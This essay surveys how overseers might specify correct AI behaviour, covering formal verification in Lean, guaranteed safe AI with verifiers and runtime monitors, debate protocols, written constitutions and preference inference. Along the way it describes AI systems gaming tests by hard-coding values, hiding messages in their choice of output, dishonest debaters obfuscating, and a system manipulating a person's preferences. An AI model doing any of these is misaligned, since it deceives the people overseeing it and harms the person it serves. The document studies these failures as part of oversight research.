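Mathematics has an exceptionally precise shared language. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The statement fits on one line and covers infinitely many cases, but the proof runs to hundreds of pages that few people can follow. Readers don't need to follow it if someone writes it in Lean, a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs, because a small program called the kernel checks every step mechanically.

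Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, a post from Stanford, applies this to the oversight of AI. His colleagues had complained that models produce text faster than anyone can read it, so people skim it and trust it. Miranda replies that this complaint assumes checking means reading everything. For a formal proof, the reader needs to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, because the kernel checks the rest. He warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof, but thinks that checking a translation from ordinary language takes far less work than checking a proof.

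The definitions on his list can be long. Mathlib, the library of formal mathematics that Lean users share, has more than 1.6 million lines by Miranda's count. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), by Lean's chief designer, Leonardo de Moura, reports that it contains over 200,000 theorems from 750 contributors. Naming one item out of 200,000 takes about 18 bits. Mathematicians can state new theorems briefly because they can refer to items already in the library, just as the Queen could choose a stamp with 1.6 bits because the options already existed. Nobody has built a comparable library for honest advice or humane treatment.

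Miranda suspects that most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be expressed mathematically. Even if so, the expression might not be short. A table with a verdict for every possible case is also a mathematical expression, but it would be too long to write out for any subject worth specifying.

A short specification is more likely to be enough in software than in love, because programmers have been building shared definitions for decades. De Moura describes an experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean. An AI agent, with little human guidance, converted the widely used compression library zlib into Lean. It then proved that compressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte, at any compression level, and decompressing the result gives back the original. The theorem takes three lines to state and covers more than 2 to the power of 8.5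 billion possible files. It is short partly because the names "compress" and "decompress" stand for whole programs. Two programs with matching mistakes could satisfy it.

De Moura also offers a shortcut for when no neat theorem comes to mind. A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. The user writes the simple version with an AI's help, and the AI then writes the efficient version and proves that the two always agree. The overseer still has work to do, but can do it in a familiar language and without considering speed.

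De Moura prefers proof to testing because a test suite covers only the cases in it, so a producer can do anything in the others. He cites a C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents and reports that it hard-codes some values to satisfy its tests. An overseer who rules on only 1,000 of 1,024 outputs has the same problem. De Moura concludes that nobody can game a proof, but this is true only of the property that someone has proved.

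Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI changes the economics of formal verification. Engineers who verified the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, and most companies would rather live with bugs than pay for that much work. An AI model can write the proofs instead, and a nonsensical proof does no harm when a checker rejects it and makes the model try again. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification, and calls this progress because a specification is "vastly easier and quicker" to write than a proof written by hand.

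The comparison with proofs is fair, but proofs are the most laborious thing in software engineering. As AI takes over the proofs, writing the specification becomes most of the work left for people, and it helps them little that the proof would have been harder. The length of real specifications has to be measured. De Moura notes that people also still have to choose between values. Anyone who specifies how a voting system or a medical device should behave is making such a choice, and somebody has to decide whose values to use. Publishing a formal specification lets others audit that decision, but people still have to make it.

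### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach from programs to AI systems that act in the world, and called it "guaranteed safe AI". Nora Ammann, one of the proponents, summarises the design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A powerful AI's proposed action goes first to a verifier, which has a safety specification and a world model, a mathematical description of what would happen if the action went ahead. The verifier lets the action through only if it can establish that, according to the model, the specification will hold. A guarantee might be that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C during operation.

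The proposal requires much less than a definition of human values. According to Ammann, the safety specification only has to identify the states that the system must not enter in a particular setting. It doesn't have to cover how well the system performs its task, what the AI should want, or how it should think. She adds that developers could reuse a world model and a specification from one AI system to the next, which would spread the effort in the way that the thermostat's corrections do.

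The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding an attempt to build this since mid-2024. In November 2025 Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had changed course because general-purpose AI models had improved so quickly that training specialised ones no longer seemed worth the money. He wanted a wider set of mathematical tools, and his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that are now connected over the internet. Dalrymple has since moved to an advisory role, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and Ammann has taken over.

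Ammann's revised plan from May, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), moves £18 million from training models to the tools. It starts with cybersecurity and leaves energy, transport and medical devices for later. The plan no longer counts on international agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers, which has become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. The programme ends in 2027. She expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and part of the programme helps people write and audit those.

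The obvious objection is that somebody has to specify the world model too. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal only moves the problem, because its proponents must now convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. The rule "keep the temperature below 15°C" is short because the world model already contains temperature, the component and everything that could heat it. The model plays the same role as "count the 1s" in the ten-digit string example, and nobody has written such a model for most of the world.

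Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, illustrates the gap with the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Formal verification assured engineers that the program would not fail through its own bugs. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Verification did not reduce the other 80%, which includes faulty hardware and the landing itself. He sees no hope of closing the gap for biology in the near term. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating some 36 trillion cells over years, starting from detailed measurements of the body's initial state. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

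Ammann replies that the model behind a guarantee must be correct but need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps for some things that could not. It does not need complete data about the starting state, and it can leave out whole layers of detail. Engineers at Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represents the contact between ball and soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot beats most human players.

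The robot is a weaker example than it looks because, as Ammann says, nobody has proved a limit on how wrong the spring model can be. Good predictions are also not enough for a safety guarantee. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, finds that errors can also enter through observation, memory, planning and later updates, and lead to unsafe decisions. One response, which *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes, is to have agents learn models whose error people can measure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws as a research goal, but says they remain hard to construct.

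Ammann's second line of defence is to watch for errors while the system runs. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and hands over to a cautious backup controller if the two diverge. This also shortens the specification, because the verifier need not show that the advanced AI will always behave safely, only that for the next couple of steps the system will stay in states from which the backup could still recover it. Hatfield-Dodds, replying to her post, objected that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, but the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor tests the model. The arrangement does need a backup that works and errors that can be detected before they do damage. An aircraft or a power grid may offer both, but it is hard to say what the backup controller would be once an AI has persuaded someone in conversation.

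Ammann accepts much of this. She thinks the approach suits well-understood fields where chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and she does not recommend it for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds finds this exasperating because advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general to show that it is important. He also calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible at all. There is not yet evidence to settle that point, and the verified firewall, if someone builds it, will provide little evidence about physical systems.

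### Accepting only what is known to be safe

An overseer who cannot say exactly which outputs are good may still be able to identify some that certainly are. A conservative predicate accepts only those and rejects everything else, good or bad. Ammann uses one to answer the argument about simulating bodies. She suggests that nobody needs to predict how ill a virus would make people in order to guarantee that it will not infect them. It is enough to pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus into the cell. Each model covers a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair could let the virus in, it cannot infect people. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. It covers only infection, however, and Dickson mentions other ways for a sequence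 to do harm, such as being inserted directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

Steve Omohundro, another of the proposal's authors, is more cautious still. In a comment on the same post, he says he never meant a DNA-synthesis machine to work out which sequences are safe. It would hold a list of permitted sequences, perhaps from a biosafety board, and refuse to make anything else. The length of such a list depends mainly on how many sequences the overseer permits. A stretch of DNA 100 bases long can take 4¹⁰⁰ forms, so naming one takes 200 bits and naming a thousand takes at most 200,000. These figures don't depend on how many of the other sequences are dangerous or how clever the AI requesting them is.

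Suppose the 176 ten-digit binary strings with at most three 1s are the good ones, but the overseer is unsure of the threshold and sets it lower to be safe. The overseer then rejects some good strings.

| Rule | Outputs accepted | Share of the good outputs | Choice left to the producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most three 1s | 176 | 100% | 7.5 bits |
| At most two 1s | 56 | 32% | 5.8 bits |
| At most one 1 | 11 | 6% | 3.5 bits |
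| No 1s | 1 | 0.6% | 0 bits |

None of these rules accepts a bad output, and an overseer who errs on the low side doesn't need to know where the true boundary lies. But lowering the threshold by just one place rejects two-thirds of the good outputs.

The last column is a less obvious benefit. When a specification accepts many outputs, the producer chooses which one to deliver, and an untrustworthy producer could use that choice to hide a message or a harmful side effect. Ammann therefore suggests demanding a proof that the solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, which leaves it a single bit of influence. Where this is too strict, she would at least limit the number of bits in the choice.

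Ashby wrote that when a regulator faces too much variety, one option is "a lowering of standards", which may make regulation possible. He called this solution somewhat trivial. With an AI verifier, the overseer lowers the standard for usefulness. The overseer now requires only that no bad work gets through, rather than good work every time, and accepts refusals.

The loss from rejecting good outputs varies a great deal. A grid operator loses little if a cautious controller runs the network slightly less efficiently for an hour. A drug company that wants AI to design new molecules loses nearly all the benefit, because a new molecule is by definition not on the list. Developers also compete, and a company whose verifier rejects nine good answers in ten will be under pressure to loosen it. Loosening it safely means finding out which of the rejected outputs were good. Omohundro leaves that to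 the biosafety board, whose members would have to judge the sequences one by one.

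## The view that human judgement can replace a written specification

The members of a biosafety board might never agree on a definition of a dangerous DNA sequence and still agree about nearly every sequence they were shown. Experts can often make a judgement well before they could write down the test for it, as when an editor notices that a paragraph is muddled or a doctor that a patient looks ill. If such judgements are reliable, an overseer could leave the correctness predicate unwritten and consult people who can already apply it. They might inspect the finished work, settle one small point in a dispute between AI systems, or write a general text that a model then applies to particular cases.

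### Recognising good work

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which allows safe automation however much a full specification would cost, states its condition in terms of two other costs. An employer can safely automate a task i if

c_A(i) < w and c_H(i) < B

Here c_A(i) is the cost of having an AI agent do the task, and w is the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. The cost of having a person verify the result is c_H(i), and the verification budget B is the most the employer would pay for that check.

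The verification cost has its own formula:

c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S_nm

The feedback latency, t_fb(i), is the time before an error appears, S_nm is the checker's stock of experience, and w is now the checker's wage. Suppose a checker earns $100 an hour and has 10 units of experience. Verification costs $10 if errors in a task take an hour to appear, but $87,600 if they take a year. An employer with a budget of $1,000 should leave the second task alone. The delay is expensive even when the checker does little during it, because somebody has to answer for the result the whole time. The paper gives the example of thalidomide, which chemists synthesised before biologists could verify its long-term side-effects. People could recognise the harm without a definition, but they did so too late.

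In this model, the specification is part of S_nm, the checker's experience. The formula assumes that experience makes a checker faster and that the checker's verdict is right. The checker learned what counts as correct from teachers, colleagues and past mistakes over many years, so the employer doesn't have to supply it.

People have to judge only the outputs they receive, so human judgement can require far fewer verdicts than a complete specification. If the possible outputs are 20 bits long, a complete predicate contains 1,048,576 verdicts, but if the producer submits only 1,000 outputs, people have to give only 1,000. But a person has to supply every one of those verdicts, and 2,000 outputs need 2,000 verdicts, whereas a thermostat needs no further input once it is set. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* accepts that someone who knows good work on sight may still be unable to write a contract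 for it, because the criteria are tacit and depend on context, and that someone who can judge one agent's work will run out of time with a hundred agents.

An unwritten specification also degrades as the people who hold it lose experience. In a simplified version of the model, people gain experience by doing the work or practising it, and lose a fixed share each year, so their stock of experience settles at the time spent divided by the rate of loss. If people spend half their time on the work and lose a tenth of their experience a year, the stock settles at 0.5/0.1, or 5. If AI takes over four-fifths of that work and nobody practises, the stock falls to 1, and verification costs five times as much. Meanwhile, the experts' corrections become training data. The log of their verdicts is itself a written specification, but the experts build it one case at a time without deciding what it should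 imply for cases it doesn't include.

### Defining "correct" by a procedure

Some work is too hard for people to judge even when it is finished. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses Go as an example. If a superhuman program proposes a move, hardly anyone can tell whether the move is good. But if two copies of the program play the game out from there, a novice can count the score at the end.

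They propose doing the same with arguments. Two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides who won. Their sample instruction to the judge is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather, because the agents pursue only the line of argument they expect to decide the matter.

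Counting primes shows how much work this can save. There are 172 primes below 1,024, but suppose one debater says there are 173. The other asks for separate counts below 512 and from 512 up, where the true figures are 97 and 75. The first debater's two counts must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong one and asks for that range to be split again. After ten splits a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some additions and one primality test instead of more than a thousand tests.

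In theory, debates of this kind let a judge with limited computing time settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In practice, debate also requires that lying be harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical matter. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits, and the judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each. When two agents competed to choose six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The judge had already learned from labelled images what each digit looks like, so the experiment tested whether debate can convey evidence, not whether it can replace a definition.

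Under this approach, "correct" means whatever the judge would conclude after hearing every argument and counter-argument, so the procedure takes the place of a written predicate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives an example detailed enough to show where the definition ends up. A researcher wants a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of existing studies, on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Part of her plan, written in ordinary language, is to leave out any study with clear methodological flaws and keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks.

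1. Debater A carries out the plan and shows its evidence at each step. Where a step calls for judgement, such as whether a certain study has a clear flaw, A estimates how likely a person is to say yes. Suppose A says 0.75.
2. The debaters draw a verdict at random with that probability. Separate copies of A and B each choose a number between 0 and 1, and the debaters add the two and drop any whole part. If the numbers are 0.6 and 0.9, the result is 0.5. This is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed and A leaves it out. Because the copies cannot confer, neither side can steer the draw.
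3. Debater B checks every step and may stop the debate at any of them.
4. If B stops it, human raters answer the question at that step. If the share who say yes is close enough to 0.75, A wins, and otherwise B wins. If B never objects, A's conclusion stands.

During training, the debaters predict what people would say, and real people answer only the disputed question. The proofs cover conclusions that people could in principle have checked by reading and thinking about the whole record. For these conclusions, the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the work, as long as small shifts in the raters' opinions cannot change the final answer much.

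Part of the predicate is in the plan, where somebody has decided that exam results are a good measure of learning and that six weeks is long enough. B can object that A has misapplied the six-week rule, but not that the rule is a bad one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version in which A writes and justifies the plan, and the raters are told to check that every step is clearly correct. The researcher then doesn't have to choose the rules, but the raters have to decide whether exam results are a good measure of learning.

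Another part of the specification is in how the procedure splits the work, because raters see only the question at the disputed step. In the deal-room case, if the debate covered each agent's action separately, raters would find nothing wrong. Someone has to make "did information pass from A to B?" one of the questions.

The raters' answers supply the rest of the predicate. The protocol defines "clear methodological flaw" only by the proportion of raters who see one, so A does well by predicting the raters, whether or not they are right about the study. The 2023 paper acknowledges that human judgement is fallible and leaves open whether its guarantees would hold if people answered some questions wrongly.

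Even a constant amount of judgement can be large. The printed protocol requires 192*d*² log 100 rulings on the disputed question, where *d* is 150 times a measure of how sensitive the conclusion is to the raters' opinions. If that measure is 1, the total is about 20 million rulings. The constants come from a proof, and a version that the researchers formalised in Lean has different ones, so this figure doesn't predict how many rulings debate would need in practice. It is still a reason to ask how many rulings are needed whenever someone says that a fixed amount of human judgement is enough.

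### Disputes that nobody can settle

A dishonest debater can also abuse the splitting. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A debater says that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that no interval contains one. Both sides can quickly test that the number is not prime, so they know that some claim is false. But finding the false claim means factorising the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The honest debater will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

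Their remedy has the opponent, now called the estimator, give a probability for each claim. The first debater then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The reward is proportional to the error. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side has any idea which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the first debater picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1 and the reward is small. Another round of this reduces it to about 0.01. A person rules only in the last round.

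The method requires arguments to be stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the parts cannot greatly change the conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, overturning that majority would take the discovery of fatal flaws in a sixth of all the studies, so the argument can survive a few mistakes. The protocol rejects a correct argument that depends on many delicate steps if the debater cannot find a more stable one. An earlier preprint defined stability with the wrong kind of probability, which made the main theorem false, and three of the researchers later found and corrected the mistake.

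Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that two AI models would reliably have equal abilities and that one of them would be honest. They use a single AI system and have the verifier check a sample of the human judgements that the system's answer depends on. This works if the answer stays the same when a small share ε of those judgements is wrong. The verifier then needs on the order of 1/ε checks, or about a hundred if a 1% error rate is harmless. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for all computations, because the verifier has to check every judgement when the result depends on all of them.

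Their opening example, a legal contract in which every passage has to be right, is an awkward case for them because one bad clause makes the answer "no". They suggest making a task more robust by asking several people and taking the majority. Suppose 100 people rule on each of 1,000 clauses. Changing about 50 of the 100,000 answers would change the verdict on one clause, so ε is about 0.0005 and the verifier needs around 2,000 checks, while reading each clause once would take 1,000. Redundancy protects against careless raters here, but it doesn't save any human effort.

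Debate does better on the contract because the opponent finds the bad clause. Picking one clause out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, which the opponent supplies. This is Ashby's supplementation, and it is probably the best argument for having two debaters. However, the definition of a bad clause still comes entirely from the person who reads the one the opponent picked.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for problems in a class called PSPACE/poly, the amount of a debate the judge has to read need grow only with the logarithm of the question's length. The "/poly" means that for each length of question, the computer may receive extra advice whose length is at most some fixed power of the question's length. For a question 1,000 bits long, the logarithm is about 10, while the advice could be a million bits long if the power is two. The count of what the judge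 reads excludes this advice, just as a verifier's one-bit verdict excludes the bits used to specify its predicate.

### A text that a model completes

Another approach is to write the specification in ordinary language and rely on a model to understand it. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses to train its Claude models. The document replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, although it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

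No text of readable length could specify what counts as correct on its own. At 10 bits a word, a 20,000-word constitution carries 200,000 bits, while specifying an arbitrary set of correct two-word replies takes 1,048,576 bits. A reader who already knows a great deal about people has to supply the rest.

Explanations make more use of the reader's judgement than rules do. A rule such as "do not reveal anyone's home address" covers only addresses. If the rule comes with the reason that strangers might use the information to hurt someone, a sensible reader can see that a child's walking route to school needs the same protection and that an ambulance crew should get the address, even if the writer thought of neither case. But the predicate then consists of both the text and its reader, so a company that trains a new model on the same document may get a different predicate.

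Anthropic allows for the possibility that Claude will misinterpret its guidance. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, meaning that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The firm rules also reduce the risk of misinterpretation by leaving less to Claude's judgement where a mistake would be worst. A sensible overseer would want both safeguards, but they are also an admission that a text of this kind cannot yet ensure that it will be interpreted correctly.

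Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have undermined an old reason for pessimism. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) had often said that it would be hard to identify human values precisely enough to put them into a machine. Barnett quotes Nate Soares, who wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Yet GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, even when they literally said something else. Barnett concluded that a solution about as good as human judgement was probably on its way.

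MIRI's researchers replied, as Yudkowsky does in the note on his early essay, that understanding human values is different from acting on them. Barnett accepts this but says his claim is about an explicit function that gives the value of any outcome and that someone could connect to a system that maximises it. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas a function returns an answer whenever someone calls it.

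This is a fair point against the idea that values are too complicated for anyone to capture. The earlier contrast between Mathlib and honest advice also needs qualifying, because a language model responds to the word "honest" much as people do, and an overseer can refer to that concept in a sentence. But a mathematician can open Mathlib and read a definition, whereas people can only learn about the model's version of honesty by trying cases and looking at the results.

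The better reply to Barnett is that matching human judgement may not be a high enough standard for the function. Critics of his post argued that a function which agrees with people about ordinary cases may still be unsafe as the target of a much stronger system, because such a system will seek out the unusual cases where the function is wrong. They also thought that small flaws in a model's imitation of human reflection could grow into large differences in its final recommendations. Barnett objected that this demands better moral judgement than people have. But people rarely face a determined search for things they would wrongly approve. A grader as good as a person might be enough to check a student's essay, but not the output of a system that has tried a million versions of it.

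### Preferences and mistakes

All of these proposals use what people do to determine what is correct, whether those people are signing off a report, ruling on a study or writing the text from which a model learns. But people make mistakes, and an overseer doesn't want to preserve those. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to tell which actions are mistakes.

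A person can be modelled as a pair (*p*, *R*). The reward function *R* scores actions by how much the person wants them. The planner *p* turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. The pair fits the evidence if *p*(*R*) equals the person's policy, meaning what that person would do in every situation. Even if an observer already knows the whole policy, so that more data cannot help, every reward function fits, because for any *R* there is a planner that ignores *R* and produces the observed behaviour.

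One of their examples is a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is even better. Her action is the same in both stories, but her reward functions are exact opposites. Watching other hands can show which story is true only if the observer already makes assumptions about how sensible people behave.

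When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this does not help here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program. Some of the simplest explanations of Alice's behaviour are absurd. She may want nothing, or she may want only to do exactly what she does at each moment, in which case she never makes a mistake. Both explanations are about as short as a description of her behaviour. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite of everything and systematically acts against those wants.

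The result depends on the programming language used to measure the length of an explanation. The sensible explanation would be the shortest in a sufficiently peculiar language, but building that language would mean putting the answer into it beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasoning well, and that observation cannot supply them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

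*Some Simple Economics of AGI* assumes that an experienced person with enough time gives the right verdict. If an expert approves a persuasive report that contains a fatal error, the log contains an approval, and the employer cannot tell from the condition c_H(i) < B whether the expert liked the report or missed the error.

Debate makes a more interesting assumption, that people judge small steps well and large ones badly. This is the kind of statement about human error that the theorem requires, and researchers can test it. The stability and robustness requirements go further, because they assume human errors are too few to change the conclusion. Many biases are too common for that. If 60% of people misjudge a question in the same direction, the majority of 101 independent raters will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely.

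The theorem is compatible with the fact that language models usually interpret people sensibly, having learned to do so from human behaviour. A model can predict what people would say about Alice without separating her wants from her errors, because it has read what people say about such things and learned their normative assumptions from the text. The separation becomes unavoidable when an overseer wants the model to do better than the people it learned from, for example by telling a patient that her preference for a treatment rests on a misunderstanding. An overseer who relies on a model for this adopts whatever assumptions the model acquired in training.

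### What a pointer saves and what it leaves owing

Saying whose judgement counts takes little information. Naming one person out of eight billion takes 33 bits, and naming one of 1,000 existing panels takes 10. An overseer who says "accept whatever this panel would accept" replaces the 1,048,576 verdicts on two-word replies with those 10 bits, and saves far more on longer outputs.

However, a panel's verdicts can depend on who its members are and how they are consulted. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which judgements of rationality differed between and within cultures. Some people changed their minds after hearing an argument, and people's accounts of their own values shifted with the order of the questions. Suppose ten yes-or-no circumstances affect the panel's answers, such as whether its members saw the whole document or a summary, and whether they could discuss it first. That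 gives 1,024 versions of the panel, and specifying which one counts takes another 10 bits.

The overseer must still supply these few bits. The panel can't, because different versions of it might choose differently, and an AI system that chose for itself would be deciding what "correct" means. *AI safety via debate* settles some of them by having the argument continue until neither agent expects to change the judge's mind. This is a reasonable choice, but someone who trusts first impressions more than long arguments would make a different one.

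The overseer has to specify much more to get the panel's verdicts without its mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to influence how much people will pay for something. Knowing that the bias exists is not enough to correct for it. It seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so somebody would have to specify its strength for each product and perhaps for each person. They conjecture, without giving a figure, that a full account of human error would contain a great deal of information that the behaviour itself does not.

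The overseer also has to settle whether the producer has influenced the panel. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI system that is unsure what a person wants and can change the person's behaviour. Suppose it is 99% sure of the person's ordinary wants, and leaving the person alone would satisfy these wants with a value of 10. It could instead make the person act as if they wanted something very easy to provide, which would be worth 100 if they really wanted it, while still satisfying the ordinary wants with a value of 9.5. The expected value of interfering is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.4, so the system interferes. Afterwards the person's behaviour is consistent with having wanted the easy thing all along. An overseer who uses human judgement as the standard therefore has to specify judgement that the producer has not distorted. In a debate, where the agents' whole task is to change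 the judge's mind, it is hard to distinguish persuasion from distortion.

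## How long specifications are in practice

Some people expect a specification to need a great deal of variety, and others expect a few lines to be enough. They disagree partly about length, which is measurable for some kinds of work. Engineers have written formal specifications for an operating-system kernel, a compiler and hundreds of small programs, and several have published line counts. These specifications are much shorter than the corresponding proofs, but their length depends heavily on what the count includes.

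### Programs that people have verified

The best-documented case is the seL4 kernel, which Kleppmann uses to show how much work verification used to take. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification states what each operation does and takes 4,900 lines of Isabelle, a language for machine-checked proofs. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures and takes 13,000 lines. The C program has 8,700 lines. The proof shows that the C program follows the executable specification, which follows the abstract one, so anyone who trusts the proof checker can ignore the executable specification. Writing the abstract specification took four person-months, while the proof took 11 person-years, or 33 times as long. The team made about 300 changes to the specification during the proof, so the 11 years may include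 some of the work of getting the specification right.

CompCert, a compiler that turns C programs into machine instructions, has a much shorter correctness statement. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, proves that

if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B

S is the source program, C is the compiled code, and S ⇓ B means that running S produces the behaviour B. B can be any behaviour except "going wrong", such as reading past the end of an array. So if the compiler finishes without reporting an error and the source program doesn't go wrong, the compiled code behaves as the source program does. The whole development came to 42,000 lines of Coq, another proof language. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* gives 100,000 lines for a later version, yet the CompCert project's website still states the theorem in one sentence.

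Cryptography would be a good test, because published standards already define what its algorithms must compute. Microsoft is using Lean to verify its core cryptographic library, SymCrypt, with the code as its engineers wrote it. A 2026 talk by Lean's developers describes the project but gives no line counts for it. The talk does report over 12,000 lines of proof for SampCert, a library that adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy and uses Fourier analysis from Mathlib.

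*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 programming problems, each with an English description, a short program and a specification in Lean. The median specification has 4 lines and the median program has 9. For the 81 harder problems, the medians are 7 and 16. The longest specification has 62 lines and the longest program has 38, so at least one specification is longer than its program. The median English description has 110 words, which suggests that translating a requirement into a mature formal language can shorten it.

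| System | Specification | Implementation | Proof | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel, 2009 | 4,900 lines | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | Abstract specification only; 7,500 lines of C verified; proof total includes libraries built for the project |
| CompCert, first version | One-line theorem and about 4,200 lines defining languages | About 5,900 lines | About 32,000 lines | Definitions cover the source, the target and eight intermediate languages |
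| SampCert, 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Over 12,000 lines | Excludes Mathlib |
| Small Lean problems, medians | 4 lines | 9 lines | Not reported | Excludes Lean's own library |

People also differ in how much they choose to specify. Another Lean benchmark, *VeriBench-FTP*, has 857 theorems for 140 small programs, or about six each. In *VeriBench*, Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026) accept that no finite benchmark can guarantee a complete description of what arbitrary programs should do. They had curators pick out the central properties of each program, so the length of a specification depends partly on how much work the curator is willing to do.

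### Counting what the specification rests on

The seL4 specification could appear much shorter than 4,900 lines. Sewell (2025), in *Splitting the seL4 Specification*, shows its top-level function, which handles an event, chooses the next thread (a running strand of a program) and activates it. The function takes only a few lines because it refers to each step by a name defined elsewhere. A reader who looks up all the names finds the 4,900 lines.

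The abstract specification is shorter partly because it leaves choices open. It allows the kernel to pick any runnable thread, or the idle thread, which does nothing. A kernel that always picked the idle thread would satisfy that part of the specification and never run a program. The executable specification contains a policy based on priorities and turns. In Ashby's terms, the programmers supplied the selection that the abstract specification omitted.

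The count also leaves out what the proof assumes. According to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that verified the kernel, the original proof did not cover 1,200 lines of start-up code and 600 lines of assembly. Someone checking everything the proof assumes would read those lines as well as the specification, 6,700 lines in all. That is a little more than a quarter fewer than the 9,300 lines in the whole kernel, although a specification written in terms of sets and lists is also easier to read than C code full of pointers.

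The hardware has no line count. Trustworthy Systems assumes that it works as specified, has not been tampered with and stays within its operating conditions. In 2009 the team also had to assume that the C compiler was correct. Later proofs extend to the machine code in some configurations, which removes that assumption for them. The seL4 project lists these proofs by processor.

Even a complete specification may not be in the terms its users need. A programmer may want to know that when program X sends a message, program Y receives it. Sewell says that he knows of no verification of even a simple example of this. The specification describes what the kernel does from one entry to the next, whereas the programmer is concerned with one program, which may be waiting while others run. Sewell proposes splitting the kernel's work into smaller steps, sometimes more than ten for a single entry, so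 that each step belongs to one program. This requires more specification, even though the kernel's behaviour is already specified in full.

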